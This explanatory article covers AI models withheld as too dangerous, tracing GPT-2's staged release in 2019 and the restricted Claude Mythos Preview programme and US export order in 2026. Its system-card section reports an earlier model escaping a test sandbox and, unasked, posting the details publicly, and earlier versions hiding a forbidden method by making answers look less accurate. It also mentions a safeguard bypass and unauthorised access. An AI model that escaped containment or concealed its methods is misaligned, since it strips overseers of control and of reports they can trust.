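# AI models withheld as too dangerous, and how governments respond

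## What it means to withhold an AI model

Withholding an AI model means finishing and announcing it, then keeping it from general use because people could do serious harm with it. The American developer Anthropic did this on April 7, 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which the company said could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic gave access to eleven partner companies and foundations and about forty other organisations under a programme introduced in its *Project Glasswing* (2026). On June 12, US officials ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from two successor models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. They invoked export control law, which requires a licence before certain goods, software or technology pass to foreign countries or persons. Anthropic complied by shutting off both models for all its customers, and set out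 its disagreement in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

In April, a company chose to withhold a model. In June, a government cut off access to models that people were already using, over the company's objection. The concern was much the same both times and comes from a property of the models known as dual use.

### Dual use

In trade law, dual-use goods have both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples, all covered by the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries. The term is broader in discussions of AI, where an ability is dual use if it serves both beneficial and harmful ends, whether military or not.

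Software security is the clearest example. Some programming mistakes let an outsider crash a machine or take it over, and both defenders and attackers have to find these flaws before they can fix or exploit them. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for being hard to break into. It let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic told the maintainers, who fixed it, but a criminal who found the same flaw could have kept using it until someone else noticed. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* quotes Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who wrote the day before the announcement that an AI good at finding flaws for defenders "can easily be repurposed for offensive purposes".

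Defenders need to repair flaws, but like attackers, they also write exploits, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw. They do this to show that a flaw is real and to decide which of many to fix first. Security teams also routinely attack their own systems with permission, which is called penetration testing. Anthropic listed penetration testing among the jobs it expected its partners to give the model. A developer that trained this skill out of a model, or blocked every request that involved it, would take a tool away from the people it most wanted to help.

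In biology, the overlap is knowledge about pathogens. A model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses might help a laboratory predict how a virus will change and prepare a vaccine for it. Someone who wanted to cause harm could use the same predictions to develop a virus that vaccines do not stop. In *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), President Joe Biden commissioned a study from the US National Academies on how AI could raise biosecurity risks and how AI applied to biology could lower them.

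The two fields differ in the barriers between a model's answer and actual harm. An attack on software needs little more than a computer and an internet connection. A biological weapon has to be physically made, and its maker may have to order synthetic DNA from a company that can check the order and the customer. The same executive order told officials to draw up a framework for such screening. But defence is slower in biology. A software maker can release a fix within days of learning about a flaw, and nobody can produce a vaccine that quickly. The case for withholding a model therefore depends partly on the other barriers in the field and on how fast its defenders can respond.

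### The options for release

An answer that helps one person may help another cause harm, so developers often try to choose who uses their models. How much control they have depends on where the model runs. A model consists of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has the weights can run it without the developer.

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, reviewed five years of publicly known systems and distinguished six levels of access in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). A fully closed system stays inside the organisation that built it. A gradual or staged release happens in steps. Hosted access lets people use the model through a website or an app. Access through an API, a connection for programmers, lets them study the model more closely, though in both cases it stays on the developer's servers. Downloadable access lets people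 download the weights. A fully open release adds everything else, including the training data. Solaiman treated gating, or choosing who gets access, as a separate decision that a developer can combine with hosted, API or downloadable access. Together, the levels and gating give the five options that matter most for the events of 2026.

| Option | Who can run the model | Example | Can the developer reverse it? |
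|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's staff | DeepMind's Gopher, as first announced | Nothing to reverse |
| Selected partners | Organisations the developer picks | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Yes |
| Vetted users | Applicants who qualify | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, October 2026 | Yes, user by user |
| Public service with safeguards | Any customer | Fable 5, June 2026 | Yes, for future use |
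| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Z.ai's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | No |

A company can use a closed model internally for months, on its own code or research. In the most closed cases, outsiders do not know that the model exists. Solaiman pointed out that only the developer can study a closed model, and that it can pick flattering examples to publish.

Selected partners and vetted users both have restricted access to a model that stays on the developer's servers. The developer approaches partners, whereas vetted users apply. Anthropic chose its partners in April 2026, and by October it was taking applications from security professionals for three tiers of access with fewer classifiers, the separate programs that block dangerous requests. A public service does not select its users and relies on safeguards, meaning classifiers and any other measures that keep the model from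 helping with harmful tasks.

As long as the model runs on the developer's machines, the developer can revoke access, limit how fast anyone uses it and watch for suspicious behaviour. Access can be revoked quickly. Anthropic received the June order at 5:21 in the afternoon and announced the shutdown the same day. Access can also be restored. By July 1 the government had lifted the controls and Fable 5 was due to return gradually, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). But a shutdown cannot undo what customers have already learned from the model, such as a flaw in somebody's software.

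Developers have less control over a model once its weights can be downloaded. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on June 16, 2026, four days after the order against Anthropic, according to the US standards institute NIST. Z.ai could later take down its own copy, but not the copies other people had downloaded. Users of a downloaded model can also weaken or remove its content filters, and the developer cannot see what they do with it. Some developers ask people to apply before they download. Solaiman called this unreliable as a technical measure, because approved users can pass the files on, but thought it had some value as an obstacle.

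Every option short of offering the weights for download depends on keeping them secure. In 2022 Stability AI, a maker of image generators, offered its model Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but they leaked twelve days after the hosted release. A company that withholds a dangerous model must therefore also guard its weights, possibly against people far more capable than whoever leaked Stable Diffusion.

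A developer can release a model in stages, by model size, user group or date, and look for signs of harm before each new stage. OpenAI tried this approach, called staged release, with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019. The pauses between stages have to be long enough to learn something. Solaiman estimated that serious research on a system's effects on society takes at least several weeks, often months, and sometimes years.

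Deciding how openly to release a model involves trade-offs. More open systems are easier for outsiders to audit and study, and they leave less power with the few companies that can afford to build large models, but more closed systems are easier to control. *Beyond Release* (2025), a later paper, adds that who benefits and who is harmed depends not only on a system's availability but also on whether people have the resources to run it, are able to use it, and find it good enough for their purpose. Large open-weight models, for instance, will not run on an ordinary home computer.

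Companies also have commercial reasons to keep models closed. Solaiman named competition and intellectual property, alongside misuse, as grounds for holding back parts of a system. In the period the survey covered, language models with fewer than six billion parameters (roughly, weights) tended to be more open, while more powerful ones tended to be closed, especially those from large companies. Either caution or the wish to sell access would produce that pattern, so keeping a model closed is, on its own, weak evidence of how dangerous its developer believes it to be.

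### The US legal definition of 2023

The idea that some models are dual use entered American law more than two years before Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" by a string of conditions, all of which a model had to meet. It had to have learned from broad data, generally through self-supervision, a method in which the training material itself supplies the right answers. It needed at least tens of billions of parameters and had to be applicable across a wide range of contexts. Finally, it had to perform at a high level, or be easy to modify so that it did, on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety. The order gave three examples of such tasks:

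- making it substantially easier for non-experts to design, produce, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically discovering and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets;
- evading human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation.

The second of these is close to what Anthropic would announce in 2026. GPT-2, whose largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, would have fallen far below the size requirement. The definition also covered models whose developers had added safeguards, as long as the underlying model had the relevant capabilities.

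Companies developing such models, or showing an intent to, had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the model weights and how they were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour. Until the department set its own technical conditions, this duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A company can estimate the number of operations before training starts, but it can't measure dangerous abilities until there is a model to test. However, computing power is only a rough measure of danger, which is reflected in the lower threshold for biology.

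These were duties to report, and the reporting section did not require a company to get permission before a release. On open-weight models, the president asked only for consultation and advice. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, found too little evidence of marginal risk to justify restricting open-weight models. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people can already do with other available tools. The agency wanted to keep the option of restricting some future classes of model and to gather evidence for deciding whether to do so.

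Those plans had little time to develop because President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The White House confirmed the revocation to Congress in *House Document 119-28* (2025). When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, the definition that seemed to anticipate it had been out of force for over fourteen months. Trump's order of June 2, 2026 revived part of the idea, with a voluntary review for models of great hacking ability. The Congressional Research Service reads the order as treating advanced AI systems as potential dual-use tools.

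### Government testing bodies

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the part of NIST that makes voluntary agreements with developers and runs unclassified tests of what their models can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemical weapons. NIST describes this role in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, whose title is the body's newest name. The body began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and still had that name during the events of spring and summer 2026.

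Its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology with more than a hundred technical staff. The institute says it tests leading models both before and after their launch. The government launched it in 2023, and techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) notes that "Safety" in its name changed to "Security" in February 2025.

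### Five questions for each case

The cases from 2019 to 2026 involve quite different models and politics, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. What did the developer say? Headlines are a poor guide here. The Decoder wrote of models "deemed 'too dangerous to release'", while Anthropic's own sentence in April 2026 was that it did "not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available", with the eventual aim of deploying such models safely at scale.
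2. On what evidence? The developer usually knows far more about the model than anyone outside, so it matters whether others could check the claim, and whether the evidence concerned marginal risk or only showed that the model was capable.
3. Who got access? A withheld model nearly always has some users, and whoever picks them decides which defenders get a head start.
4. What did officials do? They may ask for a briefing, test the model, request a delay or issue an order, and only the last of these binds the company.
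5. Did officials cite the developer? A government may act after a company's warning without acting because of it. By Anthropic's account, which MLex summarised, the June order came after the government learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

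## OpenAI holds back GPT-2, 2019

OpenAI, a research company in San Francisco, introduced GPT-2 on February 14, 2019 in a post titled *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 is a language model, which continues a given text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on eight million web pages. The company withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code, citing "concerns about malicious applications of the technology". It released a much smaller version for researchers to experiment with.

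OpenAI named four malicious uses: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money). People could already do all of these by hand, and the worry was that a model would make them cheap. The evidence in the post was about how well GPT-2 wrote. On subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, it produced a reasonable sample about half the time. It also made errors, such as writing about fires burning under water. OpenAI had fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews (trained it further on this narrower set of texts) so that a user could ask for a review with a particular star rating. But the company reported no test of whether GPT-2 would make a disinformation campaign cheaper or more effective, whereas Anthropic in 2026 could point to flaws in real software.

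OpenAI called its decision to hold back GPT-2 an experiment, wrote "we are not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model and publish it. It hoped to give AI researchers time to discuss how to publish risky work, and promised to revisit the subject in six months.

OpenAI's post does not contain the words "too dangerous to release". BetaNews, in *Fake news*, wrote that GPT-2 "may be" too dangerous. The headline of Harry Cockburn's story in The Independent on February 15 omitted the "may be", reading *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019). Two days later, TechCrunch ran *OpenAI Built a Text Generator So Good, It's Considered too Dangerous to Release*, a headline that Charles Bailey reposted on Digital Scholarship. In November, The Verge attributed the judgement directly to OpenAI in a headline that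 Slashdot (2019) copied, *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous To Share*. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, had given a more modest reason. BetaNews quoted him as saying that OpenAI could not anticipate everything the model might do, and that many people outside the company would be better at thinking of malicious uses.

### Nine months of staged release

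In February OpenAI promised more discussion but did not promise to release more models. In May it updated the post to announce a staged release, and it then published a larger version about every three months. The fullest account is *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI. It describes the whole nine months as one staged process.

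| Date (2019) | Parameters | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training text, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | The first version of the report, a model legal agreement for sharing |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

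Before releasing the 355-million-parameter version in May, OpenAI judged that its risk of misuse was higher than the smallest version's but much lower than the largest's. It thought that many others could already train a similar model. It also considered how much human help the model needed to write coherently, how people were using the smallest version, the demand for legitimate uses, and what experts advised. OpenAI published no thresholds for these factors, so outsiders could not know what finding would have stopped the release.

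From May, selected partners could study the two larger models. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the text, and the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied how extremists might use it. The University of Oregon studied bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied detection. OpenAI's standard agreement prohibited commercial use and required partners to send an update every four weeks. Partners also had to send OpenAI any paper thirty days before submitting it, and the company could block publication only on safety grounds.

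In August OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, though some of the evidence favoured caution. In early work from Cornell, readers had believed GPT-2's news articles almost as often as real ones, and OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models in general. Automatic detectors were not accurate enough to rely on. But OpenAI had also seen useful applications, such as a tool that completes programmers' code, and very little sign of misuse, and it had talked to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It planned to release the full model within a few months, though it said that a partner's findings or malicious use of the new version could change that plan.

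OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on November 5, 2019 (Synced, 2019). Other developers had already published larger language models by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release.

### How credible readers found the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of the group Politiwatch ran the reader studies, which Solaiman and colleagues included in their report. In the first, GPT-2 continued a real New York Times article from its opening paragraphs, and a person picked the most readable three or four of every twenty attempts, much as a propagandist might. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time and the two larger models' articles credible around 75% of the time. The rate for the larger models was statistically similar to the rate for real Times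 articles. In one group of readers that OpenAI cited in August, 72% judged the GPT-2 articles credible and 83% the real ones.

The second study, from October, removed the human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, all from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program then stripped out stray text such as advertisements. Kreps and McCain recruited 200 people per model through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each person read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was, from 1 to 4. The researchers added up the three ratings and rescaled the total to a credibility score from 1 to 10.

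The average score was 6.07 for the 355-million model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two scores was not statistically significant, although 19 of 200 readers gave the full model's stories top marks on all three questions, against 14 for the 774-million model. Readers often noticed errors and explained them away, but one complained that a story from the 355-million model described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Some readers suspected fake news, but none indicated that they thought a machine had written the story.

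OpenAI treated the small gap between the two largest models as a reason to release the full one. It was judging the added risk relative to the 774-million-parameter model, which it had itself published in August. The survey had found a clearer difference between the 355-million and 774-million models, but by October OpenAI had already released both. In a staged release, each stage raises the baseline for the next, so the added risk can look small at every stage even when the total is large. The survey also didn't measure whether the stories changed anyone's opinions, or whether GPT-2 saved a propagandist much work.

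### Detection and signs of misuse

If software could reliably recognise GPT-2's writing, platforms could filter it out. OpenAI's first detector used a standard statistical method based on the frequency of words and word pairs. On a test set split evenly between human and machine text, it correctly classified 88% of samples for the smallest GPT-2 and 74% for the largest. Accuracy rose to 97% and 93% when GPT-2 chose each word from only the forty most likely candidates. It fell to 76% when OpenAI fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews, which a spammer could also do.

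The detector that Solaiman and colleagues described in November used RoBERTa, another language model, and was right about 95% of the time on text from the full GPT-2. Its accuracy rose with the length of the passage, passing 90% at roughly seventy words. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. If one post in a hundred on a website is machine-written, and a detector makes mistakes on 5% of posts of either kind, then out of 10,000 posts it will correctly flag 95 by machines and wrongly flag 495 by people. About five flags in six will be false. OpenAI concluded that platforms would also need human judgement and other signals, such as how many accounts share an internet address. It published the detector while admitting that adversaries could use it to learn to avoid detection.

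OpenAI looked for signs of misuse on websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing misuse and a few explicit plans, but no working code and no attacks. Most of those involved seemed to understand little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the February announcement had prompted the discussion, which had declined by mid-May.

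This monitoring could not show what more capable groups were doing. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged that states and sophisticated criminals are hard to observe, and knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. The Middlebury researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing: right-wing extremist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist. Each version quickly picked up the vocabulary and arguments of its source. This showed that extremists could use the model in this way, though it was not evidence that any had. In a small trial, an existing detector missed most of the generated text, but it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flags on one account's posts would be grounds for suspicion.

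### Two students reproduce the full model

Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 before OpenAI did. They put their own copy online later in August, after the release of the 774-million-parameter version. They and their colleagues reported in *OpenGPT-2* that neither student had worked on language models before.

The students adapted the code for Grover, a fake-news generator that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built to study detection, changing its training objective to match GPT-2's. OpenAI had not released its training data but had described how it chose the pages, so the students could assemble a substitute. They collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, and removed Wikipedia, duplicates, very short documents and anything not in English. Training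 took about $50,000 worth of cloud computing, which a Google research programme supplied. The copy predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model on most of the standard datasets they tried. They did not test whether readers found its text equally convincing.

They justified publishing by arguing that so many people could replicate the model that holding it back protected nobody, and that large language models were the best available tools for detecting generated text. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, found replication harder. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019), he complained of confusing documentation for Google's AI chips and of having to solve problems by trial and error. Leahy intended to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

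OpenAI therefore had about six months before a public equivalent of its full model appeared, and some of that time depended on the restraint of people like Leahy. A company or a criminal group could easily have afforded the $50,000. Solaiman and colleagues conceded in November that secrecy was no longer workable, because OpenAI had already described the model and released smaller versions. The Decoder recalled in 2026 that Chip Huyen, then an engineer at the chip maker Nvidia, had thought staged release not "particularly useful in this case" because the work was so easy to replicate, but had seen some value in the precedent. Withholding a model works for longer if the developer also keeps its methods secret, but outsiders then have less information for checking its claims.

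### The dispute over publication

AI researchers in 2019 normally published their trained models, and many disliked OpenAI's decision. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard's *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) described the reaction of academic language researchers as largely negative. Among other things, they complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reported that others considered the decision a sensible precaution. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a contributor's article in The Gradient, defended it, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

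Accused of hype, OpenAI replied that it did not know how serious the threat was and wanted to start a conversation about publishing before the question became more important. This matched what it had written in February. It also meant that OpenAI had withheld the model partly to attract attention.

A second complaint was that outsiders could not check what OpenAI had written about the full model without access to it. The partnerships and the published samples, about 250,000 per model, partly addressed this, but OpenAI chose the partners and could end their access. Stanford researchers later proposed in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) that independent audits take place during a staged release and that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors need not fear losing it if they publish unflattering results.

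The third complaint was that secrecy harms science and defence. The Grover team argued for releasing large generators because their model was good at recognising its own output. Solaiman and colleagues replied that release also enables misuse, and that no defence is perfect. They accepted that sharing models privately could disadvantage researchers who cannot afford to train their own. They suggested vetting researchers once for access to several models instead of negotiating each agreement separately.

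Some of the norms OpenAI hoped for took shape that year. The Grover team initially held back its largest models, Hugging Face kept some of its own unreleased, and Salesforce published a language model with an analysis of its effects on society. OpenAI also began a project on publication norms with the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and other organisations. But communication remained poor. Gokaslan and Cohen tried several times to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions and failed, and OpenAI wrote that it mostly could not find out how far other groups' replications had progressed. Releasing a model in increasing sizes did not become standard practice. The Decoder described the industry as moving instead to testing models, adding safeguards and then releasing them. OpenAI offered GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, through an API.

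### The House hearing of June 2019

In February OpenAI had asked governments to monitor the spread of AI technologies and their effects on society. It also suggested in a footnote that politicians consider penalties for misuse. It did not ask for limits on what developers could release.

The main official event was a House Intelligence Committee hearing on June 13, *National Security Challenges of Artificial Intelligence, Manipulated Media, and "Deepfakes"* (2019). Clark was one of four witnesses. Fake footage of Facebook's chief, Mark Zuckerberg, had spread on Instagram the day before, the Associated Press reported in PBS NewsHour's *'Deepfakes,' manipulated videos under scrutiny by House committee* (2019). A crudely altered video of Speaker Nancy Pelosi had also recently gone viral. Adam Schiff, the committee's chairman, traced his concern to Russian hacking during the 2016 election. He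 also mentioned text, imagining a "troll farm" that used algorithms to flood social media with false stories.

*Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2019) described GPT-2 to the committee at some length, including the staged release and the partnerships. Nobody named the model at the hearing, where Clark spoke only of OpenAI "thinking about different ways to release" its technology. Members asked mainly about video, election interference and whether social media companies should be liable for what users post. Representative Chris Stewart came closest to the GPT-2 question when he asked whether the algorithms behind deepfakes should be open to everyone. David Doermann, who had run the Pentagon's research programme on detecting manipulated media, said yes, since adversaries would learn the techniques anyway and the public needed the tools. Stewart accepted this with some hesitation, and the discussion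 moved on.

Clark asked the government to measure how fast the technology was improving, put more money into detection and educate the public. In his written testimony, he suggested that large-scale regulation might be necessary later, but warned that technical controls on such a general technology could stifle research.

OpenAI staff also discussed GPT-2 with others in government, including the Global Engagement Center, a US body that dealt with foreign disinformation. Neither Solaiman and colleagues nor The Decoder, looking back in 2026, mentioned any law, rule or order that cited GPT-2, but neither surveyed legislation, so such a measure may still exist. On the available record, officials neither tested the model before release nor asked for a delay, and they left every decision about its release to OpenAI. The company's warning became a small part of an existing debate about fake video.

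### What became of the feared harms

When OpenAI published the full model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". In 2026, The Decoder wrote that the feared harms had never materialised, and suggested that OpenAI had released the full model partly because alternatives were already available.

Withholding the model probably does not explain this outcome. The students' copy had been public for more than two months by November, and OpenAI still found no significant move towards misuse in its monitoring. A more likely explanation is that GPT-2 was not good enough to be worth misusing. Solaiman and colleagues observed that producing convincing messages consistently, without much human supervision, was still difficult. They expected this to change as models improved and became easier to use, so GPT-2's harmless record is weak evidence about the risks of the far more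 capable text generators that followed.

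## Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, it reported that the model had found thousands of serious zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's developers) in real software within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. OpenAI, by contrast, had judged GPT-2's danger mainly from how well it wrote.

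Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic gave the technical details in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026). They wrote that the company had not explicitly trained the model to hack, and that its skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision. If that is right, other developers will reach similar abilities just by building better programming models. Anthropic expected this to happen before long.

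### The flaws and the test scores

Anthropic supported its claim with three examples of flaws that maintainers had since fixed. The first was the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Searching that system took about a thousand runs of the model, which cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The second was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw, but Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical and thought it would be hard to exploit. In the third example, the model combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to give an ordinary user complete control of a machine.

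The model did nearly all of this without human guidance after the first request. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it one evening for a way to take over a machine remotely, and found a working exploit the next morning. This matters for misuse because lack of skill is one of the things that holds attackers back.

Anthropic also compared Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, previously its most capable model. The scores below come from Carlini and colleagues and from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on Mythos Preview.

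| Test | Task | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions | 83% | 67% |
| Firefox 147 | Turn known browser flaws into working exploits | 181 successes | 2 successes in several hundred attempts |
| Open-source crash test | Cause the worst possible failure from about 7,000 starting points | 10 complete takeovers | No complete takeovers |

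On Cybench, an older set of hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved all 35 that Anthropic ran on every attempt, so the company concluded that the test was no longer informative. The gap on CyberGym may be smaller than it looks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives Opus 4.6 a score of 74%, following a note in a later Anthropic system card.

The Firefox test started from flaws that Opus 4.6 had found and that Mozilla, the browser's maker, had already fixed. The test left out browser defences including the sandbox, which contains the damage from an attack, so a successful run would not have compromised a real user's browser. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. When Anthropic removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. It could exploit four different flaws in all, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

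### Anthropic's reason, and the other warnings in the system card

In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it had decided against general release "largely due to" the model's hacking skills. Carlini and colleagues explained that they expected powerful models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because software developers would use them to fix mistakes before shipping code. Earlier automated testing tools had also raised fears of helping attackers before they became a standard part of defence. But attackers might gain more in the short term if AI developers released such models carelessly. Limited access would give defenders time to repair the most important software before similar models became widely available.

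No rule required Anthropic to withhold the model. It stated in a footnote that its voluntary policy on catastrophic risks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this. Under that policy, Anthropic assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, models acting against their developers' wishes, and the automation of research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Its decision to withhold the model because of hacking was a separate judgement, and, as with GPT-2, outsiders had no published threshold to check it against.

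The system card contained other alarming findings, but they were not why Anthropic withheld the model. Anthropic could not be confident whether the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make known biological weapons. It applied classifiers that block such requests, and judged the remaining risk very low but not negligible. It thought the risk from new kinds of biological weapons would stay low even if it released the model to everyone. Experts who tested the model found it strong at pulling together published research but poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones. In a trial where biology PhDs used it to construct a catastrophic scenario, no participant produced a plan without critical shortcomings.

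The most widely retold episode involved an earlier version of the model. A simulated user put it in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, and told it to try to escape and send a message to the researcher running the test. It succeeded, and the researcher received the email while eating a sandwich in a park. Without being asked, the model then posted details of its escape on several obscure but public websites. It did not get hold of its own weights, which Anthropic said were on a separate, better-protected machine.

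Earlier versions also hid what they had done in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. One of them obtained an answer by a forbidden method, then reasoned that its final submission should not look too accurate. Anthropic found no clear case of such concealment in the final version. It called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model, meaning the one that most closely followed its developer's intentions. It also said the model probably posed the greatest risk of harm from misalignment, because people would trust it with more and its rare mistakes could do more damage.

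These findings worried Anthropic, but it kept using the model. Staff had worked with early versions since February 24, after a 24-hour safety review that the company introduced for this model. Anthropic also gave the model to partners, with a warning not to use it where a reckless action could cause harm that is hard to reverse. It would not give the same abilities to people it had not chosen.

### How Project Glasswing worked

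The eleven launch partners were Apple; the cloud providers Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft; the chip makers Nvidia and Broadcom; the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks; the network equipment maker Cisco; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Anthropic did not name the forty or so other organisations in the announcement, but all of them build or maintain critical software. The partners and the other organisations could search their own products and open-source code for flaws, under terms that allowed only cybersecurity work.

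Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After those ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of text) the model read and $125 per million it wrote. They could use the model through Anthropic or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so three of the partners also sold access to it. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security, of which $2.5 million went to two projects through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Volunteers who maintain open-source programs could apply for access through a separate scheme.

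In return, partners were to share their findings with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic would publish a report within 90 days. The company suggested that an independent body with members from government and industry might eventually take over such work. Anthropic had already been discussing the model's abilities with US officials.

The partners got a model with fewer restrictions than a public one would have. Anthropic used classifiers to monitor three kinds of activity: prohibited uses such as writing computer worms, high-risk dual uses such as developing exploits, and ordinary dual uses such as looking for flaws. It did not block any of them, since defenders need to do much of this work. If a partner's employee misused the model, the classifiers would raise an alert, but the model might already have answered. Anthropic was therefore relying mainly on its choice of partners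 to prevent misuse.

Anthropic said a wider release would require safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to block the prohibited uses in a public model, along with the high-risk dual uses in many or most cases. Mythos Preview was less than half as willing as Opus 4.6 to help with misuse in Anthropic's adversarial tests, but the company did not consider the model's refusals enough. It planned to try the new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model that posed less risk. Anthropic set no date for a wider release and no reliability threshold for the safeguards.

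On June 2, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it was adding about 150 organisations to the original fifty or so. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's requirements. In October, the company moved existing members into the "Specialized Access" tier of its programme for vetted security professionals.

### Unauthorised access

Within two weeks of the announcement, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model on April 7, the day Anthropic announced the restrictions, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and on documents it had seen.

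Other outlets repeated the story without confirming it. Fortune (2026), crediting Bloomberg, wrote that one member of the group worked for an outside contractor. Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) summarised Bloomberg's report, including the detail that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It also said it had found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

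If Bloomberg's account is right, the group could run the model but did not have its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. That would make the episode much less serious than a theft of the weights. But the restrictions would still have failed on their first day, and Anthropic would have gone two weeks without noticing, or without saying so. Access can leak through any contractor connected to a restricted model, and Anthropic was about to add many more organisations.

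### Why outsiders could not check the flaws

Carlini and colleagues wrote that over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. Publishing the details would have helped attackers find them, so Anthropic described many of its findings only in general terms. The team acknowledged that this made some of its claims "difficult to verify".

As a partial remedy, Carlini and colleagues published hashes of some reports and exploits. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Nobody can work out the file from the hash, but once Anthropic releases the file, anyone can confirm that it is the one the company had in April. The company promised to release the files for each flaw within 135 days of telling the maintainers about it. Until then a hash proves very little, and Carlini and colleagues conceded that the files could have been empty.

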